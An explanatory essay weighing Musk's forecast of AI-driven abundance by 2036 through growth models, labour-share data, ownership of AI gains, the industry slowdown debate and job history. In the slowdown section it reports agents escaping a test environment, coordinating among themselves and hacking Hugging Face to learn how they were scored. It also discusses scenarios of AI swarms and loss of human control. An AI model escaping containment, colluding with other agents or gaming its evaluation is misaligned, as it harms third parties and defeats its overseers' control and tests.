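Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) argue that growth could become about ten times faster, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. They argue that AI workers can multiply much faster than people, and that a larger workforce produces more ideas as well as more goods, which pay for still more AI workers. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out such growth. That is a fairly modest conclusion, because such growth could still be unlikely.

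Explosive growth would not necessarily raise wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume that tasks are automated in order of the computing power they require, starting with the least demanding. Each step makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the work people still do, but it also pushes displaced workers to compete for that work. Building more machines helps raise wages as long as production still needs some human work.

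The outcome depends on whether human work has a hardest task. If it does, machines can eventually do every task. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations of this case, where full automation takes 5 or 20 years, output grows up to ten times as fast as usual, and wages collapse as the last tasks are automated. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages may rise forever. Wages can also collapse and then recover if AI quickly takes over a large block of office work but many difficult tasks remain.

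In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo is less gloomy about wages. He assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. People would still earn something, because employing them frees up computers for other uses, but never more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. He finds that wages would on average be higher than before AGI but would stop rising with the economy, so workers' share of total income would shrink towards zero.

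Korinek and Suh also add to their model things that machines can't make more of, such as minerals. These can stop growth and worsen the fall in wages.

These models support an important part of Musk's argument, that if machines can do everything, very fast growth follows from ordinary economics. But the modellers assume the ability that Musk predicts, so their results are not evidence that it will arrive, let alone by 2036.

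Musk seems to expect growth at the extreme end. He endorsed a post on X by Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advised people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) read this as growth of 100% a year. At that rate, an economy would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI, but they think growth above 10% a year is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would double incomes in about 15 years. Faster growth would require quick automation across the whole economy, including research, without AI-driven cyberattacks destroying much of what it adds. Somebody would also have to be able to buy the output, or companies would have no reason to invest in producing it.

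People would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines make. This matters for Musk's prediction because he expects those things to become nearly free. If robots cut the price of a meal to a few cents, people would spend most of their money elsewhere, and further improvements in cooking robots would add almost nothing to GDP. Moll and Imas acknowledge that GDP may miss some of the improvement in people's lives. Musk could therefore be more right about living standards than the growth figures would suggest.

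They have bet money that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

### The evidence by late 2026

AI is improving fast enough to make the 2024 inputs look outdated. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by the November 2026 report public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

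METR's results are good evidence that AI can do long or difficult work, but much weaker evidence about the economy as a whole, because the tasks are largely software tasks and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that are easy to check. When a model succeeds half the time, someone also has to check which results are right, and that person can become the bottleneck. METR does not measure how many companies use AI or whether robots can do physical work such as repairing a roof.

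The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Part of AI's contribution to this growth came from construction and equipment. A new data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the same month that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, an increase at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

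These figures show no productivity boom yet, but they don't prove Acemoglu right, because an effect of 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to see in them. Even Aghion and Bunel's estimate of nearly 0.7 points a year would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in a single year's data.

Korinek, who models full automation, and Jones, who stresses weak links, worked with three colleagues on scenarios that show how long the uncertainty could last. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published them in September 2026. By 2030, AI makes US GDP 1.6% larger in the modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one, where growth reaches 15% a year. The researchers don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, which diverge almost entirely after 2027. They point out that the muted effects on jobs so far are consistent with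 either a small change or the very beginning of a large one.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected of AI. Putting the median answers into the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario, so the public appears to expect considerably more than Acemoglu does. The scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, so they are a poor guide to Musk's full argument. Still, an economy a third larger in 2030 would be exceptional by historical standards but far short of abundance in his sense.

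Erdil, who helped write the case for explosive growth, now expects full automation later than Musk's timetable requires. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040. That is four years after the date by which Musk expects money to be irrelevant, but much closer to his forecast of 10 billion robots by about 2041. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. These are one informed person's judgements, and some other forecasters expect these changes sooner while others expect them later.

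## The objection that the gains will go to the owners of AI

Some people who think Musk is right about the machines, and that the economists who expect small gains are wrong, still doubt that everyone would get a high income. They think the owners of AI would keep most of the gains unless governments decided to share them.

Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor who founded Khosla Ventures, takes this view. In July 2026, after Musk told The Economist that money wouldn't matter in 2036, Khosla wrote on X that this would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He linked to his 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, which warns of a world where "a small elite thrives while the rest face economic instability", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

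Khosla agrees with Musk about much of the technology. He argues that computers and the internet helped people do more with their own brainpower, whereas AI can replace it. So AI could eventually do most jobs in fields such as health care, law and retail, and produce enough for everyone to live comfortably. But he thinks lost jobs, lower wages and falling prices could just as easily deepen inequality. He thinks the outcome depends on elected politicians, and he doesn't predict that they will act. Khosla invests in AI, which gives him a financial reason to talk up the abundance but not to warn that it may go mostly to people like him.

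### How income moves from workers to owners

Most people get a share of what the economy produces because somebody needs their work. A small example shows what could happen if nobody needed it.

Ann owns a farm and Bob works on it. Together they grow 100 sacks of grain a year. Ann can't bring in the harvest without Bob, so she pays him 60 sacks and keeps 40. Then robots arrive that can do everything Bob does. The farm now produces 1,000 sacks a year after the cost of running them. A robot that does Bob's job costs 10 sacks a year, so Ann has no reason to pay Bob more than that. Average income has risen from 50 sacks to 500, but Bob's has fallen from 60 to 10.

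If Bob owned a tenth of the farm and its robots, he would get about 100 sacks a year without working. The government could also restore his old income by taxing Ann 50 sacks, or 5% of the harvest, and giving them to him. She would still have 940. In a real economy, the people in Ann's position are the owners of chips, AI models and robots, and of the land the machines need.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain that the gains from earlier machines did not all go to their owners because those machines needed workers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate equipment, each piece earns them less and wages rise. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between 20% and 40%. Robots that need no workers would remain useful however many there were, and the owners'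 share would rise towards 100%.

Incomes would then be about as unequal as ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest figure recorded for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after full automation, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. A family whose only asset is a modest house would fall behind, because a house can't be used to make robots.

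The economist Brian Albrecht stresses how much this departs from the historical evidence. He notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most studies find companies can't easily swap workers for machines. Trammell and Patel agree about the past and cite a review of 2,419 such estimates. These come from an economy where machines needed people, so they are weak evidence about one where machines don't. But they show how much the objection depends on nearly full automation. If people remained essential for even a few important tasks, demand for their work could soar and their share of income might rise. Musk can't easily dismiss the objection, because he predicts the kind of world where it applies best.

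Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, made the academic case well before ChatGPT. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) describes two ways AI can widen inequality. Inventors can charge more than their invention cost them, especially while a patent keeps rivals out. AI can also reduce demand for human work, which lowers wages and moves income to the owners of other things needed for production.

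Korinek and Stiglitz don't conclude that workers must lose. If redistribution is cheap enough, the winners can compensate the losers and still be better off, as Ann is. They compare this to insurance. People who didn't yet know whether they would be inventors or workers would want to insure against losing their livelihood to a machine, but nobody could have bought such a policy before anyone had thought of AI. On this view, a tax that compensates workers does roughly what that insurance would have done. But a legislature would still have to pass the tax, which is Khosla's point.

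### The case that competition will share the gains

Musk answers that AI companies will compete for customers and prices will fall. Earlier technologies support his argument. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their technology created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Computer makers became very rich, but a student can now buy a laptop far more powerful than any computer from 1970.

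Workers did well too. Their share of US national income stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until 2001, while businesses automated a great deal, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises an argument by Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that people found new work that others valued after farm labour declined. Thompson also doubts that today's property laws would survive AI powerful enough to do everything. He may be right, but whatever replaced those laws might not be fairer.

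In these precedents, though, people bought the cheaper goods with wages, and displaced farm workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. If Ann had a rival, the two would compete to sell grain to Bob, but he would still have very little to offer for it. Falling prices would also hurt anyone in debt. 席 (2026) observes in *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*, a Chinese commentary on Musk's interview with The Economist, that a family's mortgage doesn't shrink when AI makes production more efficient.

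Competition would help Bob more if it made the robots themselves cheap. He might then save up and buy one, although he would still need land and energy to use it. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the gains eventually go to the owners of whatever machines can't make more of, such as land. They see this as an opportunity, because a government can tax land heavily without reducing the supply. Trammell and Patel are less hopeful, because natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income and they think that share could stay low for a long time. A tax on resources can't raise more than the resources earn, so it would leave most of the new wealth untaxed.

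People without capital could also go on working for one another. Even if the owners of capital had no use for their labor, they could farm, cook and cut hair much as they do today, and be no poorer than they are now, as long as they kept enough land and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that superhuman machines, or people who had made themselves superhuman with technology, would claim more and more of the scarce resources and push everyone else below subsistence.

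The amount of competition among AI companies is hard to predict. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a July 2026 speech that AI could become a cheap commodity that any small business can use, or a few companies could dominate it. Barr explains in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that companies with more data and computing power can build better models, which then help them build the next ones. Open models make it more likely for now that AI will become a cheap commodity, if Musk is right that they are only about a year behind.

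### The fall in the US labour share

The labour share of income is falling, as would be expected if AI were already moving income from workers to owners. In the third quarter of 2026, American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income (all the income generated by production in the country), according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This is likely to be the first year since records began in 1929 that they receive less than half.

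The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 53.0% for the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This figure differs partly because the Bureau counts only nonfarm businesses. That excludes, for example, the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which the national accounts count as income although none of it is wages.

Pay can rise even as workers' share of output falls. Hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, about half as fast as output per hour.

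AI probably explains little of the decline in labor's share so far, because much of it came before the AI boom. The share averaged 61.7% in the 1990s and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the boom. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones.

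The fall has many other possible causes. In a November speech that EconoTimes reported, Barr named technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. GDN Online adds the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad. Barr also said that part of the fall comes from changes in how income is assigned to labour and capital. For example, a dentist who owns her practice can take her earnings as profit instead of salary if the tax is lower, and the statistics then count them as income from capital. But he said that a downward trend remains after adjusting for such changes, and that the decline had been particularly steep over the past year.

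*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, disputes that the decline is a problem and argues that the country needs companies to retain more of their earnings. Whether or not that is right, workers' share of income has been falling for about 25 years and no government has reversed it, which is a reason to doubt that politicians would respond quickly if AI sped up the decline.

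### Musk's reply that the public can own shares

Musk has said that there will be too many robots for a few people to hoard. He gave The Economist a more practical answer, that more of the public can own part of a company once it lists on the stock market. In the farm example, this would be Bob buying his tenth.

A stock market listing does let small investors buy shares that they otherwise couldn't. Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025 that an American saver couldn't use a retirement account to invest directly in xAI, while the sultan of Oman could invest in it directly. They also found that private companies' share of US corporate capital had risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Small investors who can buy only after a listing miss the years in which a successful start-up grows fastest.

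Also, many people who can buy shares own few or none. The Federal Reserve published its latest survey of household wealth, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), in October. Only 19.0% of families owned shares directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). Many more own shares through retirement accounts, but 42% of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel. The richest tenth own 88% of the shares that households hold outside retirement accounts (Liverance, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*, 2026). The richest 1% own more than half of the country's stock wealth (International Business Times, *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs*, 2026).

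If AI made shares ten times as valuable, the typical direct holding would grow to $300,000. At a payout of 3% a year, it would bring in $9,000 annually. Musk could fairly reply that $9,000 would buy far more once robots had made everything cheap. But a family with no shares would get nothing, and many families can't start buying now. In another Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited, 31% of respondents didn't have the cash for a $500 emergency.

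Small shareholders may also have little say in a company. Musk told The Economist that he needs enough votes to protect his companies' long-term plans from investors who care about the next quarter. That may be good for the companies, but the public could then own a large part of the robots without deciding what they do.

In the same interview, Musk was also open to large-scale redistribution, which is a better answer than the stock market. But by giving that answer he concedes most of Khosla's argument, because redistribution is a political decision.

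Trammell and Patel think that taxing the rich would become easier in one way. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work, and that reason would disappear if machines did the work. But workers nobody needs can't win anything by striking, and a government with a robot army could ignore protests. They still think democracy could survive, but they don't think it will by default.

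### Countries without the machines

Musk's promise at the White House covered "everyone in the world", but a government can share out the gains only if it can tax the machines or their owners, or owns some of the machines itself.

The United States is in the best position to benefit, because it has most of the leading AI companies and many of their shareholders. China also has AI companies, and Musk told The Economist that it is strong in manufacturing, electricity and robots but mainly lacks advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates has energy, and American companies are building data centres there.

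Bangladesh has much less to tax. Its clothing industry grew because people there would sew for lower wages than people elsewhere. Many poor countries have developed similarly, by importing machinery and know-how for their underused workers to use. Trammell and Patel note that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. If robots could sew more cheaply than anyone in Dhaka, poor countries could no longer develop this way. Each country's income relative to others would then depend mostly on how much capital it had at the start.

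A government in that position could tax its land and minerals, but foreigners often own these. Trammell and Patel give the example of South Africa, where foreigners own about half of the natural resources. They also calculate that even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, those countries would receive only about 5% of the world's income.

Even 5% of a much larger economy could be a lot of money. If world output grew tenfold, 5% of it would equal half of everything the world produces today. Trammell and Patel are mostly concerned with each person's share of output, whereas Musk's promise is about living standards. A country could fall far behind the United States and still become much richer than it is now, if it had some claim on the output.

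Poor countries could also try to attract robot factories, which wouldn't need a skilled local workforce and could go almost anywhere. But the factories would be hard to tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of that capital as the other after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, and within a year if it is 100%. Countries competing for robots could easily end up taxing them at almost nothing.

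An international agreement on a minimum tax would stop this, but a country that attracted enough machines might soon be too powerful for the others to punish. Trammell and Patel think sharing the proceeds between countries would become even more valuable than it is today, but they call hoping for it "even more utopian".

Software is the most promising exception. A clinic in Bangladesh could use an open AI model to help diagnose patients without owning a data centre or receiving payments from the US government, though it would still have to pay for the medicine.

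## The view that the dangers of AI must be dealt with first

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects much the same abundance as Musk. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and make economies grow much faster. But he thinks this depends on keeping AI safe and under human control, and by September 2026 he had concluded that companies were improving it too quickly to do that.

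### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. He published the essay on 12 September. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to what employees have. The team checks the company's safety practices and how it trains its models, and reports incidents.
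2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and find ways to verify that everyone is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six people from METR now had this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

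Amodei argued for acting now partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to companies using AI to build the next generation of AI. Each better model can help build a still better one, and he fears this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

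The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries about what a more capable swarm could do. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this estimate, so it is best read as an informed guess. He has better evidence that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, since he says similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

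Some people who have worked for Amodei are more alarmed than he is. Earlier that week, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

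Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when Musk and others called for a pause. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

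Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a company may benefit if everyone slows down together. That possible benefit is a good reason to put the rules into law, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

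Amodei moved further in that direction on 30 November, when he proposed principles for legislation in a second essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader slowdown at the frontier.

### The problem of China

Amodei concedes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as fearing that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would then run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he fears, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

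Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. Even if American companies used up their whole lead, they would probably not gain that much time unless China slowed down too.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the gap is larger still. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

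A deal on Amodei's terms would be hard to get. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to hold back China's progress. Amodei may therefore have to choose between keeping the American lead and getting the global agreement that his third step requires.

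Bauschard questions whether a lead in AI models matters as much as Amodei thinks, since drones also require minerals, factories and engineers. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China would keep control of its AI weapons. This criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei treats these as separate dangers and says that China could still use AI as a weapon if it avoided losing control of it. Bauschard's other warning, which is harder to answer, is that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if they thought an American company was about to gain a lasting advantage.

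### Musk's agreement and his own estimates of the risk

Altman and Musk both backed Amodei within hours. Altman wrote on X that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Seventeen days later, at the White House, Musk predicted an age of abundance.

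Three words don't show how much of the plan Musk supports. But he has been talking about the risk for years:

| Date | What Musk said or did |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development |
| May 2024 | Put the chance of the good outcome at 80% |
| July 2026 | Called the risk "not zero" and thought it unlikely that humans would be in control in ten years |
| 12 September 2026 | Wrote "Dario is right" |
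| Late September 2026 | Put the chance of the good future at 90% and the chance that AI replaces humanity at 10% |

Musk made the July statements in an interview with The Economist. He argued that expecting people to stay in charge was like expecting chimpanzees to be in charge of people, because AI would be so much more intelligent. He said he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. If there were a stop button, he added, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. The editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, recalled him once giving odds of 10 to 20% that killer robots would wipe out humanity, and asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same chance of killing him. He said yes, but added that nobody could do anything about it, according to *Elon Musk on AI*.

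That sounds very different from "Dario is right". The timing may explain some of the change, because Musk gave the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). Even in July, he wasn't entirely fatalistic. He supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a partly private, partly public regulator, and suggested that the leading companies hold a call every week or two and let competitors review their models early.

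Musk and Amodei still disagree about losing control of AI. Amodei regards it as one of the main dangers, whereas Musk expects it to happen within about ten years and thinks people will probably be fine. If Musk is right, no government could guarantee a universal high income in 2036, because AI would decide whether people got one. His comparison with chimpanzees isn't reassuring on that point, because they are an endangered species.

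Someone can predict abundance and still want to slow down. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80%, as Musk said in 2024, and the chance of a bad one is 20%. Abundance is then four times as likely as a bad outcome, so he can truthfully call it "by far the most likely". But if two more years of safety research would cut the chance of a bad outcome to 10%, the chance of abundance would rise to 90%, so somebody who badly wanted abundance would have a good reason to wait.

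The example assumes that extra time reduces the risk. Amodei (2026) defends this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies train their models and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. If the odds were fixed, waiting would only postpone the benefits.

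A listener at the White House could not have learned any of this from the quoted remarks. "Most likely" leaves room for other outcomes, but those could have ranged from a slower boom to human extinction. Reporters who followed AI closely would have known more, because several outlets had covered Musk's reply to Amodei and he had just signed a safety accord. Kinnard also listed him that day among the executives who wanted safety measures to catch up.

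Everyone else could easily have concluded that Musk saw no serious danger. Standing with a president who had called the warnings a hoax may have discouraged him from repeating them. Grech (2026) had already noted in *Dario Is Right* on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the slowdown since Trump attacked it.

### The case against delay

Trump mainly argues that slowing down would give China an advantage. He also called the idea behind Amodei's proposal a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Speaker Mike Johnson made the China argument more soberly, saying that the country can't have a moratorium on AI because "we will lose our edge to China" (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House*, 2026). Leavy (2026) also supports the president on this point in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

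Amodei shares the worry about China and isn't asking for a moratorium, so he and Johnson differ mainly over how much of the lead to give up for safety. On the day of the lunch, Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot". If that is true, American companies could slow down more than Amodei's critics suggest without losing the lead.

Huang told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September that companies should "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He told CBS that the United States should move as quickly as possible but that this didn't mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. A few weeks earlier, he had advised labs that felt out of control to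 pace themselves (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

Even if Huang is right about 2030, the botnet Amodei describes could do enormous damage without ending the world, and Hubinger's estimate covers a whole decade. Huang also has a financial interest in fast AI development, because Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train AI.

Zuckerberg argues that each lab has both a duty and a reason to go only as fast as it safely can, ABC News reports. He expects competition to push companies in that direction (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Customers avoid products that harm them, so competition should work for a chatbot that gives bad advice or an agent that deletes its owner's files. It works less well when the harm falls on somebody else. Hugging Face, for example, was hacked even though it wasn't the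 one testing OpenAI's agents.

The most serious harm from delay is that, if AI is going to cure most major diseases, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any slowdown. Amodei raises this point himself. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 30 million preventable deaths. About 8 billion people are alive today, so if the bad outcome means that everyone dies, cutting its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. By this rough calculation, a one-year delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The two-year delay in the earlier example would result in 60 million preventable deaths and save 800 million lives on average.

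Someone who puts the risk at zero, as Huang does for the years to 2030, will see only harm in a delay. But if the risk is 10%, as Musk estimated in September, even a fairly small reduction in it would justify waiting a year. The calculation fails if the delay doesn't make AI safer, for instance because Chinese companies carry on and take the same risks. It probably also overstates the harm, because Amodei wants to slow the improvement of AI models and not their use, so medical researchers could go on looking for cures with the models they already have.

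## Whether AI will change jobs or remove them

There were never many human computers, the people in Musk's example who did calculations by hand. One of the largest groups, the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, opened in 1938 and employed about 450 people at its height, according to David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human* (2005).

During the Second World War, women at the University of Pennsylvania calculated the paths of artillery shells for the US Army. Calculating one path took about 20 hours with a desk calculator. ENIAC, an electronic computer finished there in 1945, could do it in about 30 seconds. Six of the women whose work ENIAC was about to replace became its first programmers.

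The job of human computer took roughly two more decades to disappear, because early electronic computers were rare, expensive and not fully trusted. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962, he asked for Katherine Johnson, a mathematician at NASA, to check the machine's figures by hand. Dorothy Vaughan, who had run one of NASA's computing groups, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her colleagues. These famous cases don't show what happened to most human computers. But Musk chose an easy example, because a small occupation that shrinks slowly is unlikely to leave many people without work.

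### What happened to telephone operators

Telephone operators are a harder case, and economists know much more about them. In the early 20th century, operators connected each call by plugging a cable into a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches to connect calls in more than half of the US telephone network.

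AT&T converted cities to mechanical telephone switching at different times. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used the difference in timing to compare cities that had just converted with similar ones that hadn't yet. They also matched individual women from one census to the next to see what operators were doing ten years later.

After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Young women who reached working age afterwards were still as likely to have a job as before, with more of them becoming typists and secretaries or working in restaurants. A decade later, women who were already operators at the time of the switch were more likely than operators in other cities to be in a lower-paying occupation or not working.

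Musk's reply to the reporter at the White House applies well to the later entrants, but the reporter's interruption, "Not if they haven't got a job," applies to the women who worked at the switchboards.

### Why automation has left work for people

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it can do, but it can also make workers more productive, which increases the demand for them.

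The second effect depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. Suppose software lets an accountant prepare twice as many tax returns, and the price of a return halves. If customers buy twice as many returns, there is work for the same number of accountants, and if they buy three times as many, accountancy firms have to hire. But most people need only one tax return a year, so half of the accountants would probably have to find other work. Customers would have money left over, though, and would spend it on other things that somebody has to make.

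Some of that spending goes to new kinds of work. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that nobody held in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have predicted web design, for example, so being unable to think of new jobs today is weak evidence that jobs will run out.

All of this requires that people can do the new work better or more cheaply than machines can. Mechanical switches could connect calls, but they couldn't type letters or wait at tables, so young women could move to those jobs. If a machine could have done all three, customers would still have saved money on telephone calls, but they would have spent it on work done by machines.

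People can keep a job even if machines are better at it, as long as there are too few machines to do all the work. If computer chips were worth more than lunches, a robot that could make either would make chips, and a person would cook lunch. But Musk expects billions of robots, which would put the cook in the same position as Bob on Ann's farm. People might still find work but earn too little to live on.

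This has already happened to horses. Railways increased the demand for them in the 19th century, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Then engines became good at short journeys and farm work too. The United States had around 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

With superintelligence and capable robots, the condition would fail for nearly all work, almost by definition, as long as the robots cost less than a living wage. The main exceptions are jobs where customers want a human being. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still pay to watch humans play chess. Many parents will want a human teacher for a five-year-old, and many defendants will want a human jury. There could be quite a lot of these jobs if people were rich enough to spend heavily on one another's company, but it is hard to know how many. At the White House,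 Musk relied on the past, when the condition held, rather than on these exceptions.

### Evolving roles and optional work

Musk's remarks at the White House about evolving roles are also hard to reconcile with his forecast, ten months earlier, that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, because people would still have to do the jobs that had evolved.

Hilotin reads the White House remarks as describing a transition in which demand for human labour could stay strong while the work itself changes. This is the most charitable reading, and Musk has described something similar. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2025 that AI would take over computer-based jobs "like lightning" but that skilled trades would last longer, according to IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Desk Jobs 'Like Lightning' in Resurfaced Clip* (2026). Office workers would then move into physical work for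 some years, until robots could do that too.

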